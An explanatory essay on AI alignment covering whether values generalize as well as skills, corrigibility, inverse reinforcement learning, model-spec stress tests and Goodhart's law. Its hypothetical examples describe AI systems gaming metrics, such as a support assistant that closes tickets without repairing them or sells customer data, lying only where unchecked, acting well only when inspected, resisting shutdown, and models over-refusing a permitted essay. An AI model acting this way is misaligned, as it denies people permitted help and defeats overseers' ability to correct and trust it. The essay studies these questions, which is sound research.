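The other mechanism works once a model is pursuing a goal on its own. Suppose that, by chance, nearly all the logarithm problems in its training data had answers beginning with 2. The model learned to calculate logarithms, but it also picked up a habit of writing 2 as the first digit. It then has to predict how a suspension bridge will behave in a storm. It needs the logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.70, but writes 2.70 out of habit. The result conflicts with its other calculations, or the simulated bridge behaves absurdly. A capable model will trace the error back to the habit and ignore the habit next time. It would do this whether its goal was to keep the bridge standing or to make it fall, since both require the right logarithm.

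Suppose the same model was also trained by raters who liked flattery, and it came to value both kindness and making people depend on it. The second value doesn't make a calculation come out wrong or a program crash, so if the model notices it, whether it tries to remove it depends on its other values. It may decide that it dislikes flattery, or that it dislikes kindness, or it may merge the two into a new trait. Its reflection settles on whatever its current values approve of, even though those values are flawed.

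A model can repair a skill only if it already thinks clearly enough to notice the failure and find the cause. Some values could also repair others. If the model cares much more about honesty than about being needed, reflection will probably lead it to reject flattery. The effect of reflection on values therefore depends on the values the model started with, and reflection need not make them worse. The correct logarithm of 5,000, by contrast, does not depend on anything the model wants.

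### What human evolution shows

Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes. It gave them hunger, sexual desire and a capable brain, which later let them travel to the Moon, far outside anything their ancestors had faced, and invent contraception. Yudkowsky treats this as the only known case in which an optimization process produced general intelligence, and says the skills generalized but the original objective did not. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but have no wish to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with calculations about genetic fitness. Similarly, a student whose heart races before an algebra exam tries to calm down, because that reaction helps people escape tigers but doesn't help them solve equations, yet the student doesn't see contraception as a malfunction to correct.

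In *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. Evolution could influence what people learn only indirectly, through their genes, whereas developers train the whole AI system directly. Genes build a brain that has certain drives and can learn, but the brain then learns for a lifetime without any feedback about genetic fitness, so it is hardly surprising that people don't care about fitness.

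Pope also explains the sudden rise of human ability differently. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most animals lose nearly all that learning at death, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 passes to the next generation, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times faster than through evolution. AI training discards far less of what it learns, so Pope sees no comparable source of sudden gains. He adds that each modern person grows up in the modern world and learns from it, and so is the result of a new training run rather than a system "trained" on the savannah and then moved to a city.

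These objections seriously weaken the analogy, but the feedback argument doesn't depend on it. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and replaces it with a story. A demigod named Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them pain, hunger and a liking for sweet food, tests them in Africa, and finds that they do well. She leaves, and returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Ev chose the drives deliberately, as a developer would, so Pope's point about indirectness has less force against this story. The drives produced the behaviour she wanted only among the options available in her test, and people later invented others.

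Whether Ev should be disappointed is unclear, since people still have children and are not extinct. Byrnes claims only that she would be surprised and that developers might be too. A reader of his essay replied that developers describe what they want in far more detail than Ev did, through court judgments, works of philosophy and millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions to them. Developers also don't have to be away, as Ev was for 100,000 years.

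### The case that values generalize further

Beren Millidge defends the opposite claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He points to reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. A reward model is often a small component on top of a large network, and developers rarely put much effort into it, yet it works. Millidge takes this as evidence that judging is easier to learn than acting. But the small component can draw on everything the large network knows, so its size shows only that judgement is easy to extract from a model that is already skilled. This is close to Millidge's own view, since he argues that people love discussing their values, so a model that learns to predict their writing learns about those values with little extra training.

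He also thinks that uncertainty is easier to handle in judging than in acting. A system that is uncertain whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it. If it is uncertain how to repair a line, it has to explore, because no default assumption will give it a method. This caution protects people only when the system detects its own uncertainty, so it won't stop an assistant that is confidently wrong about what customers like.

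He also argues from the theory of computation, where checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. Similarly, most people can say whether they would like to live in a city without traffic jams, but very few could plan one. Yudkowsky denies that this helps with powerful AI, because people won't be able to tell what its plans would lead to. They are describing different tasks, judging an outcome and judging a plan. A fully described outcome is fairly easy to judge, but a plan for a new drug or financial system doesn't come with a reliable description of its outcome.

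Millidge's remaining evidence comes from people. He thinks they seldom mistake bad situations for good ones, and that most of their troubles come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it. Young children know what they want, and complain when they don't get it, years before they can get it for themselves. But the developer's job resembles that of a parent who hopes to raise a generous child, which is harder than a child's task of knowing its own wants.

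Millidge doesn't think the problem is solved. He says he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in the parts of a system that act without explicit planning. He also warns that a strong model trained against a weaker reward model may find answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

### Two meanings of "generalizes further"

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Millidge mostly compares a model's judgement with its skill, asking whether it can recognize a good outcome that it couldn't bring about. Byrnes offers himself as an example, since he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a model whose skills still work in a new situation will still use them for the intended purpose.

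Millidge's and Yudkowsky's claims can both be true of the same assistant. Suppose the internet provider starts selling satellite connections, which never came up in training. The assistant can correctly sort 95 of 100 finished satellite tickets into good and bad service from their descriptions, but it has the skill to repair only 60 of 100 faults. Its judgement therefore extends further than its skill, as Millidge says. When it handles tickets itself, however, it closes 20 of the 60 it could repair without repairing anything. Its skill carried over to 60 tickets but the intended goal to only 40, as Yudkowsky says.

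So a high score on moral questions is good evidence for Millidge's claim but weak evidence against Yudkowsky's. Soares anticipated such scores in 2022 and said they would not reassure him. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he doesn't think this would make a cleverer chimp any more willing to give up its hunger for genetic fitness. Still, a model that already represents human values well may need only little training to connect them to its actions, so Millidge's evidence is relevant to how hard the developers' job is.

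Experiments are needed to find out whether training makes this connection firmly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports one method whose effect faded on tests further from the training data. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He allows that a mix of strange, alien drives may be producing the good behaviour of present systems, and argues that, if so, similar mixes could plausibly produce good behaviour in more powerful ones.

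### Whether supervision can supply the missing feedback

The two sides disagree mainly about the last premise in the list, that people are a source of correction. Optimists point out that developers train models on human preferences as well as on facts, so a model with the wrong values loses reward just as a model with false beliefs does. Pessimists answer that such a model loses reward only if its answers get low ratings. When a company penalizes every lie it catches, the model may learn to be honest or to lie only where nobody checks.

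An optimist can reply that reward serves to shape the model's habits of thought, so it doesn't have to measure human wishes perfectly. A model with good habits may never aim at reward at all. Byrnes accepts something like this for people, since he doesn't want to take cocaine, however rewarding it would be. But he thinks that over the long run, as technology improves, whole cultures drift towards things that trigger people's drives more directly.

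The reply also doesn't explain how the developers would find out that the habits had gone wrong. They might use ratings, tests or their own impressions, which are all imperfect measures too but may be good enough to prevent the worst outcomes. People give inconsistent answers about how satisfied they were with a phone call, but they say very reliably that they don't want to be killed. Their answers can guard against such outcomes as long as they understand what the AI is proposing to do.

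Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much the AI does between one human check and the next. He divides discovery into three activities: producing ideas, selecting the ones that work, and building further ideas on those. This cycle works in any field because the world shows which ideas are false and which plans fail. The cycle also keeps creating options that nobody has considered. If people take part in every turn of the cycle, they can judge each new option and tell the AI what they think, so alignment can keep up. If the AI runs the cycle by itself, its skills keep improving while it has to apply its values to one unfamiliar choice after another.

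For example, the support assistant might invent ten new repair methods a week. A manager who reviews all ten each week can reject the one that works by wearing the customer down. If the manager waits a year to review them, there will be 520 methods, many built on earlier ones, and the bad method may be part of half the others.

On this account, the optimists are right about closely supervised AI and the pessimists have a serious case about autonomous AI. Byrnes leans towards pessimism. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models could not run the full cycle to any significant degree, so people were still doing the selecting and building. He expected developers to remove this limit, and models now do much more of their work alone. He does not claim to know whether an AI's good motives would survive many unsupervised turns of that cycle, and calls the prospect "neither fine-by-default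 nor doomed". He also doesn't expect tests before release to settle the question, since he has observed a great many people and still can't say what humanity will be like in the distant future.

If Byrnes is right, an AI's values should become less reliable the longer it works between checks, even when its skills stay just as reliable. Neither Millidge's comparison of judging with acting nor the story of human evolution tests this directly.

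### Whether a model would repair its own values

People would have less correcting to do if the model helped them. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an AI corrigible if, among other things, it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes and stay in control. If such an AI has a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants, it can still work out that the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate, so it will help to improve it. Christiano concludes that developers only have to get close enough to the intended values for the AI's own efforts to bring it closer. He calls the region that is close enough a "broad basin of attraction".

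This directly answers the example of flattery. A corrigible model that noticed that it valued making people dependent would report this, because it would expect its developers to want to know. Its values would then have an outside reference, the developers' opinion of them. Christiano also thinks the necessary knowledge is easy to acquire. A model doesn't need a precise theory of human preferences to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to mislead them.

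Christiano distinguishes this from an AI that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals. A small difference in those goals would give the second kind of AI a reason to resist, and it would stop cooperating. He also grants that if a model has to learn corrigibility, that learning can fail in unfamiliar situations like any other, in which case the model's desire to be corrected would itself need correction.

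Yudkowsky expects this failure because an AI that lets people switch it off can't finish its task. He says training a capable planner to accept this is like training a system that has understood arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system may learn the exception for the questions in its training and then drop it on harder ones. MIRI looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one, but didn't find it. The comparison with arithmetic assumes that the AI has another goal that a shutdown would frustrate. Christiano's AI is supposed to want what its overseer currently wants, which includes being switched off when the overseer presses the button.

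*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects on more practical grounds that correction stops once the visible faults are fixed. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. The builders will find and fix the leaks, but whether the ship would survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear depends on faults that don't show up on a lake. To deal with those, they need a theory of waves, salt and metal. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes behaviour in situations unlike those they can test. An AI that is willing to help can't do much, because it too is guessing what it will want after years of learning.

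The benefit of testing can run out quickly. Suppose a model has 100 faults, 80 of which can show up in tests, and each round of testing removes half of the visible faults that remain. The total falls from 100 to 60, then to 40, 30, 25 and 22.5. Further rounds bring it closer to 20 but never below. Later rounds may even do harm, because the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which can hide the behaviour while leaving its cause in place.

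The essay grants that each repaired fault improves the odds a little, but still rates this way of building advanced AI as almost certain to fail. It bases that rating on an exercise of imagining, for several possible designs, faults that would pass every test and emerge later. It also admits that someone who sets out to imagine such faults may come up with too many. The 20 hidden faults in the example could as easily be 2, and neither side can count them.

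## Whether behaviour and written rules can pin down values

Even an AI that is open to correction has to find out what people want. It can watch what they do or read what they have written, but neither source fully settles the question.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This is useful when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to define, as with scrambling an egg. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Developers at Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

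The program needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how wants turn into actions. A common choice is noisy rationality, which means that people usually pick the better option and make big mistakes less often than small ones. In its simplest form:

log(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = value of A − value of B

Suppose a driver takes the coast road on 73 percent of trips and the motorway on 27 percent. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the coast road is worth one unit more to the driver. A driver who chose perfectly would take the coast road every time, and an observer would learn that it was better but not by how much.

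Some ambiguity remains even if the behavioural model is right. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best, and that someone who gets the same reward for everything might do anything. The doubling is harmless, but a more serious ambiguity shows up only when circumstances change. The driver may like the sea or dislike the lorries on the motorway, and these explanations predict different choices once the lorries have their own road.

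Watching people in several environments can help pin down their values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that observing a noisily rational person in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover their reward, apart from a constant added to every reward. But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no number of demonstrators is enough when the environment includes certain factors they can't control.

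### One policy, several explanations

These results assume that the observer knows how well people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behaviour if:

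planner(reward) = observed policy

They also assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. The observer can already predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer can't help. They prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, given the right planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy.

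Suppose the internet provider wants its assistant to learn from a technician who repairs dead lines on Mondays but on Friday afternoons closes the tickets without repairing anything. At least four explanations fit her behaviour.

| Explanation | Monday reward for repairing / closing | Friday reward for repairing / closing | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner with reward R | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the highest reward |
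| Self-defeating planner with reward minus R | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows a fixed list: repair on Monday, close on Friday |
| Wants working lines but gets tired | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the highest reward unless she is tired |

All four explanations predict the same actions, but an assistant that tries to give her what she wants would act differently under each. If it accepts reward R, it copies her and closes tickets on Friday. If it accepts minus R, it closes tickets on Monday and repairs lines on Friday. If it thinks she has no preferences, it has no reason to do anything. Only the explanation that includes tiredness leads it to repair lines all week.

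### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for the technician's whole policy is a million bits long. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any compatible explanation into a program for that policy. If the instruction takes 200 bits, no compatible explanation can be shorter than 999,800 bits.

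The perfect planner is easy to build from the policy. Whatever she does gets a reward of 1, everything else gets 0, and the planner chooses the action with the highest reward. If this construction also takes 200 bits, the whole explanation needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The explanations that use the self-defeating planner and the fixed list are about as short, so all three are close to the shortest explanation possible.

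The explanation that includes tiredness is probably longer, since it has to specify how strongly tiredness and every other weakness affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that such details make the explanation longer, but they label this a conjecture and do not prove it.

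They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one that reverses the sign of the technician's reward and has her planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. These two changes add almost nothing to the program. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the right explanation in a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first.

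Asking the technician what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. An observer who believes her answer assumes that people tend to say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and point out that people must share many of them, since they constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

### Whether the problem is special to values

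Learning facts takes assumptions too. If a thousand cables have failed in the rain, that fits both the theory that rain damages cables and the theory that rain damages cables only until next Tuesday. But a preference for simplicity picks the sensible theory, and rain the next day will test it. The theorem shows that simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible account of what a person wants, and that observing more of their behaviour doesn't test it.

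Inferring beliefs from behaviour poses the same difficulty. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work, or may have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns for a person who faces 10 situations with 4 possible actions in each. The person's policy supplies 30 independent numbers, but a full account of their patience, rewards and beliefs has 431, of which 400 describe beliefs about what each action leads to.

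Knowing either an agent's beliefs or its preferences makes it easier to infer the other from its behaviour. Researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about where to serve by assuming that the players wanted to win the game. Economists often do the reverse, assuming that people's beliefs are accurate to infer their preferences. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to an agent's whole model of the world, which can also be only partly inferred from its behaviour.

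The theorem is therefore about inferring what is in a person's mind, and it applies to beliefs as well as values. Values are harder for an AI to learn because it can usually learn facts without knowing what people believe. It can find out whether wet cables fail by wetting one. What the technician wants is a fact about her, which the AI can check only through her or other people. This makes more precise the claim that the world corrects beliefs but may not correct values.

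### Which assumptions are enough

Shah and colleagues tested how much an observer has to assume to infer what people want from their behaviour. They simulated people with various weaknesses, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, searching for rewards on 14-by-14 grids. A program inferred the rewards from their movements, and the researchers calculated how much reward a perfect planner would collect by relying on that inference.

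| What the program assumed or learned | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned how people plan, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned how people plan from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned how people plan, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The weak assumption that people are roughly competent made the difference between near-total failure and fairly good results. That assumption was true of the simulated people, but real people have weaknesses that nobody has listed. When the simulated person planned perfectly, programs that had to learn how the person planned reached about 87 percent, while a program with an exact model of the planning reached 98.1 percent.

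Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that the standard behavioural models can produce large errors if the observer is even slightly wrong about how patient people are or what their actions lead to. A tiny change in the observed behaviour can have the same effect. These results describe worst cases, and the success of Google Maps suggests that typical errors can be tolerable, at least when a mistake delays a driver by only a few minutes.

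A reward that explains behaviour well in one environment may also fail in another. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. One method had mixed the goal with details of the original body, and the robot trained with it failed completely. A second method separated the two, and the robot trained with its reward developed a new way to crawl.

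### Values stated in words

A company can avoid much of this guesswork by writing down what it wants. Developers now train language models on long documents that do this, called model specifications or constitutions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that these documents fail to settle.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, including versions in which the user clearly favours one side. In one of these, a user preparing to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google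 and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value on a scale from 0 to 6. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced wide disagreement across most of them.

This disagreement isn't necessarily a fault in anyone's document, because different companies want different things. A better test uses five models that OpenAI trained to follow the same published document, its Model Spec. Three AI judges voted on whether each answer complied. In a random sample of scenarios, all five models failed in 1.1 percent of cases, counting answers that the judges found ambiguous. Where the models disagreed strongly, all five failed in 5.1 percent of cases. The rate rose from 0.7 percent in the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7 percent in those with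 the most.

If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping would violate a safety rule and refusing would violate the rule to assume good intentions. In other cases the rules didn't specify enough. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and some offered no alternative, but the judges found all the answers equally compliant.

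The judges often disagreed too. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed, for example, about a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. One judge accepted it because it contained no false statements, while another thought the omissions broke the rule on factual accuracy.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Even so, all five models passed in 76.1 percent of the random sample. A shared failure is also not always caused by a flaw in the document. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present any point of view when asked. Their training may have taught them something different from the text.

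If a specification requires a model to respect users' choices and also to protect them from harm, no measurement will show which rule should take priority when they conflict, so someone with the authority to decide has to choose. Technical manuals contradict themselves too, but if one page gives a broken cable as the meaning of a red light and another gives a loss of power, a technician can unplug the cable and check.

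Developers can make such decisions one at a time and test the results. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* broke Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, then tested models on them in long, adversarial conversations. Testing each rule by itself is feasible, but 205 rules form 20,910 pairs, and any pair could conflict in a situation the writers didn't imagine.

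### Knowing values and acting on them

Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that a short instruction can't capture what people want. In his example, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre. A device that grants exactly this wish might throw her out of the building. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things nobody would think to mention.

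Current language models understand such a request. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI more optimistic. Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, stating them in a form that people can inspect and use, and caring about them. He thinks GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to the second. It gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what users meant instead of what they literally said. Developers could therefore measure human values by asking a later model whether an outcome is good, and its answer would be about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

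Barnett cites a 2017 talk as evidence that MIRI once expected this to be difficult. In it, Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because the instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that the whole alignment problem is close to being solved.

Yudkowsky replied in a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that the essay had always been about the complexity of what developers have to make an AI want, not about what an advanced AI could understand. On this view, a model's knowledge of human values is one more set of accurate predictions, like its knowledge of chemistry. The model could have that knowledge without sharing the values, just as a con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do without caring about them. Barnett quotes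 Soares as saying that most of the problem lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all".

Barnett's argument still has some force against this reply. If a reliable judge of outcomes exists, developers only have to make an AI care about the judge's verdict, which is much shorter to describe than every detail of human values. But a short description doesn't guarantee that training will produce that goal, since "get the ticket closed" is short too. The judge would also have to be right about outcomes that no one has ever faced, where ordinary human judgement is a doubtful standard.

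Barnett emphasizes that GPT-4 not only answered questions about values but also followed users' intentions in practice, which looks like acting on values. The theorem shows why this evidence is incomplete. To conclude that a model cares about its users, developers have to infer its goals from its behaviour, which puts them in the position of the observer watching the technician. A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is to pass inspection will act alike wherever the second predicts an inspection. Unlike the technician's observer, developers can copy the model, put the copies in thousands of altered situations and examine the network itself, but they still need assumptions to interpret what they find.

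Language models also show that the theorem matters much less in practice than it once did. A model trained on human writing learns how people explain one another's behaviour, for example that a technician who skips repairs on Friday afternoons is probably tired. It learns the assumptions behind these explanations as facts about how people judge each other. The theorem still holds, because somebody has to decide that those judgements should count as evidence of what people want. Developers make that decision whenever they train a model on human ratings or explanations.

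Values and facts therefore differ in kind, but by less than the theorem first seems to imply. An AI can often find a missing fact by investigating, but if people haven't decided what they want or whose judgement counts, it can't find the answer however skilled it is. Most of the support assistant's early closures don't involve an undecided question, because everyone at the company agrees that a problem isn't solved while the line is still dead. But the company would have to decide what the assistant should do if a customer asked it to cancel the line that carries an elderly parent's emergency alarm.

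## How much damage a small error in the objective does

A company that knows what it wants still has to turn that into an objective, and it will rarely get the objective exactly right. The internet provider might list repaired lines, short waits and polite answers but forget customers' privacy. An assistant that is slightly bad at repairs leaves slightly more lines dead, but the effect of forgetting privacy is harder to predict. A skilled assistant might never misuse anyone's data, or it might sell the data to pay for faster repairs.

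### The claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that leaving one human value out of an objective can make the future nearly worthless. He claims that a future shaped by goals that don't reliably inherit the details of human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". As examples, he imagines minds that each lack one important human value. The first doesn't get bored, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels as if it has helped a friend without helping anyone. The third makes real discoveries but gives no weight to conscious experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this third mind is possible.

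He claims only that more than one part of human values is essential in this way, not that every error is fatal. He also doesn't expect a powerful mind to notice the gap and fill it. An efficient system explores for a while and then keeps using the best option it has found. Evolution happened to give humans a wish for constant novelty, which is just one way of balancing exploring with using what has already been found.

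One reader of the essay objected that complicated values may have a simple purpose. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scored positions with a function of 8,000 parts, but if its engineers had lost that function, they could have built another as good from the aim of winning. Another reader replied that people, unlike the engineers, have the complicated values themselves as their goal, because they care about friendship and discovery for their own sake, whatever purpose these served in evolution.

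### Learned concepts and hard optimization

Yudkowsky's examples resemble the mistakes of someone who writes down a list of values and forgets an item. A person who tried to define a human face in words might forget the nostrils. A neural network trained on photographs rarely omits a whole feature. It gets many details slightly wrong, but the faces it draws usually look like faces. If a model learned human values equally well, the future it aimed for might be worse than the best one but still have value.

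However, an image generator produces a plausible face, not the most face-like image possible. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and meaningless patterns. A learned concept can therefore be accurate in ordinary cases and badly wrong at the extremes, which is where a system would look if it were searching for the best possible future. Developers can avoid this by building systems that imitate good examples instead of maximizing a score. But imitation alone makes it hard to do better than the examples, so developers who want superhuman performance have a reason to add reinforcement learning.

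The strength of the optimization matters most when the error in the objective is small. An AI that wants only paperclips has a large error, and would do little for people even if it optimized weakly. A smaller and more realistic error would be a support assistant counting misleading statements as honest if they are technically true. In ordinary chats, it would write nearly the same answers as an honest assistant. Their answers would differ once the company told both assistants to search through thousands of possible sentences for the most profitable one that still counts as honest.

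Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on nobody being able to step in. Another reader of his essay agreed that relentless optimization of a slightly wrong goal would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one system gained an overwhelming advantage. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Laws and social pressure already restrain people and companies whose values are imperfect. Having many AIs instead of one does not guarantee safety, though, because competition among them won't protect privacy, for example, if they all lack a concern for it.

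### Two goods and 100 units

A small calculation shows what decides the damage. A planner has 100 units of some resource to divide between two goods, a and b. People may value the goods in different ways:

- a + b, if the goods replace each other perfectly, like two brands of rice.
- √a + √b, if each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, but a lot of one partly makes up for having none of the other.
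- √(a × b), if no amount of one makes up for having none of the other, as with food and drinking water.

The table compares a planner that omits b from its objective with one that has the right objective but wastes a tenth of the resources.

| Value to people | Right objective, no waste | Objective omits b | Right objective, a tenth wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| √a + √b | 14.1 | 10 | 13.4 |
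| √(a × b) | 50 | 0 | 45 |

In the last two rows the best split is 50 units each, while the planner that omits b puts all 100 into a. The omission loses none of the value when the goods are interchangeable, 29 percent in the middle case, and all of it when people need both. The waste reduces the value by between 5 and 10 percent in all three cases. The harm from an omission therefore depends on how well the other goods can replace the missing one. Yudkowsky in effect argues that several human values, like food and water, cannot replace one another.

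Leaving out one of two goods is a large error, but some smaller errors in values do no more harm than ordinary inefficiency. Suppose the planner includes both goods but weights a twice as heavily as it should, so that it maximizes 2√a + √b. It then splits the resources 80 to 20, which gives people 13.4, the same as the planner that wastes a tenth. For goods that people need together, the corresponding mistake is to maximize a × a × b. The planner then chooses about 67 and 33, and people get 47.1, which is better than the 45 they get from the wasteful planner.

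A lack of skill can do just as much damage. A planner that has the right objective but doesn't know how to produce b will deliver 10 or 0 in the last two rows, the same as the planner that omits b. But the unskilled planner has a reason to learn how to produce b, or to ask someone who knows. When people need both goods, more resources help only one of the two faulty planners in the table. With 1,000 units, the wasteful planner delivers 450 and the one that omits b still delivers nothing.

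### Goodhart's law and its conditions

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. At first the target encourages useful work. Later, when researchers run short of time, they publish many versions of the same paper, so the count rises while quality falls.

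*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this has to happen. In the paper's model, people care about several features of the world and want more of each. A robot's objective also treats more as better, but it counts only some of those features. Resources are limited, every feature has a lowest possible level, and the robot pursues the same objective forever.

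They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature the objective includes. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the value to people eventually falls below any chosen level. One condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Formally, the set of states that are feasible and have at least a given value must be compact, which means closed and bounded. This holds, for example, if the benefit of each further increase in a feature, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero, under some further assumptions about how benefits and resource use add up. The other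 condition is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. They put only revenue and engagement into the objective because the others are harder to measure. In the simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens when the objective contains any other pair of these features.

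Neth thinks the theorem leaves out part of the problem because it excludes every value function with a lower limit, and an incomplete objective can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that people end up worse off than they started. In his example, people value the sum of happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources allow at most 3.32 of both at once. A robot that counts only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. That total of 4.25 is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each.

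He proposes that pursuing an incomplete objective to the end is worse than doing nothing if some omitted feature is above its lowest level today and every possible world with that feature at its lowest is worse than today's. In the two-goods example, suppose the planner starts with 10 units in each good and 80 unused. If value is √a + √b, it rises from 6.3 to 10 when the planner puts all 100 units into a, so even the faulty objective helps. If value is √(a × b), the same move reduces it from 10 to 0.

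Both results describe the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies: stopping the robot from changing the omitted features, and letting people revise the objective at regular intervals. They prove that combining the two can lead to the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure the features they left out because they couldn't measure them. He suggests a more modest rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse overall and then looking for a better objective. This rule may not find the best outcome, and it works only if someone can tell that things are getting worse, whereas a customer whose data the assistant has sold may not find out for years.

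### Errors that leave nothing out

An objective can include everything people care about and still lead to a bad result. Suppose the planner with two goods maximizes 1.01a + b. It weights the goods almost equally, but it always gains slightly by moving another unit from b to a, so it puts all 100 units into a. If people need both goods, this allocation is worth nothing to them. The small difference in weight causes this only because the planner also wrongly treats the goods as interchangeable.

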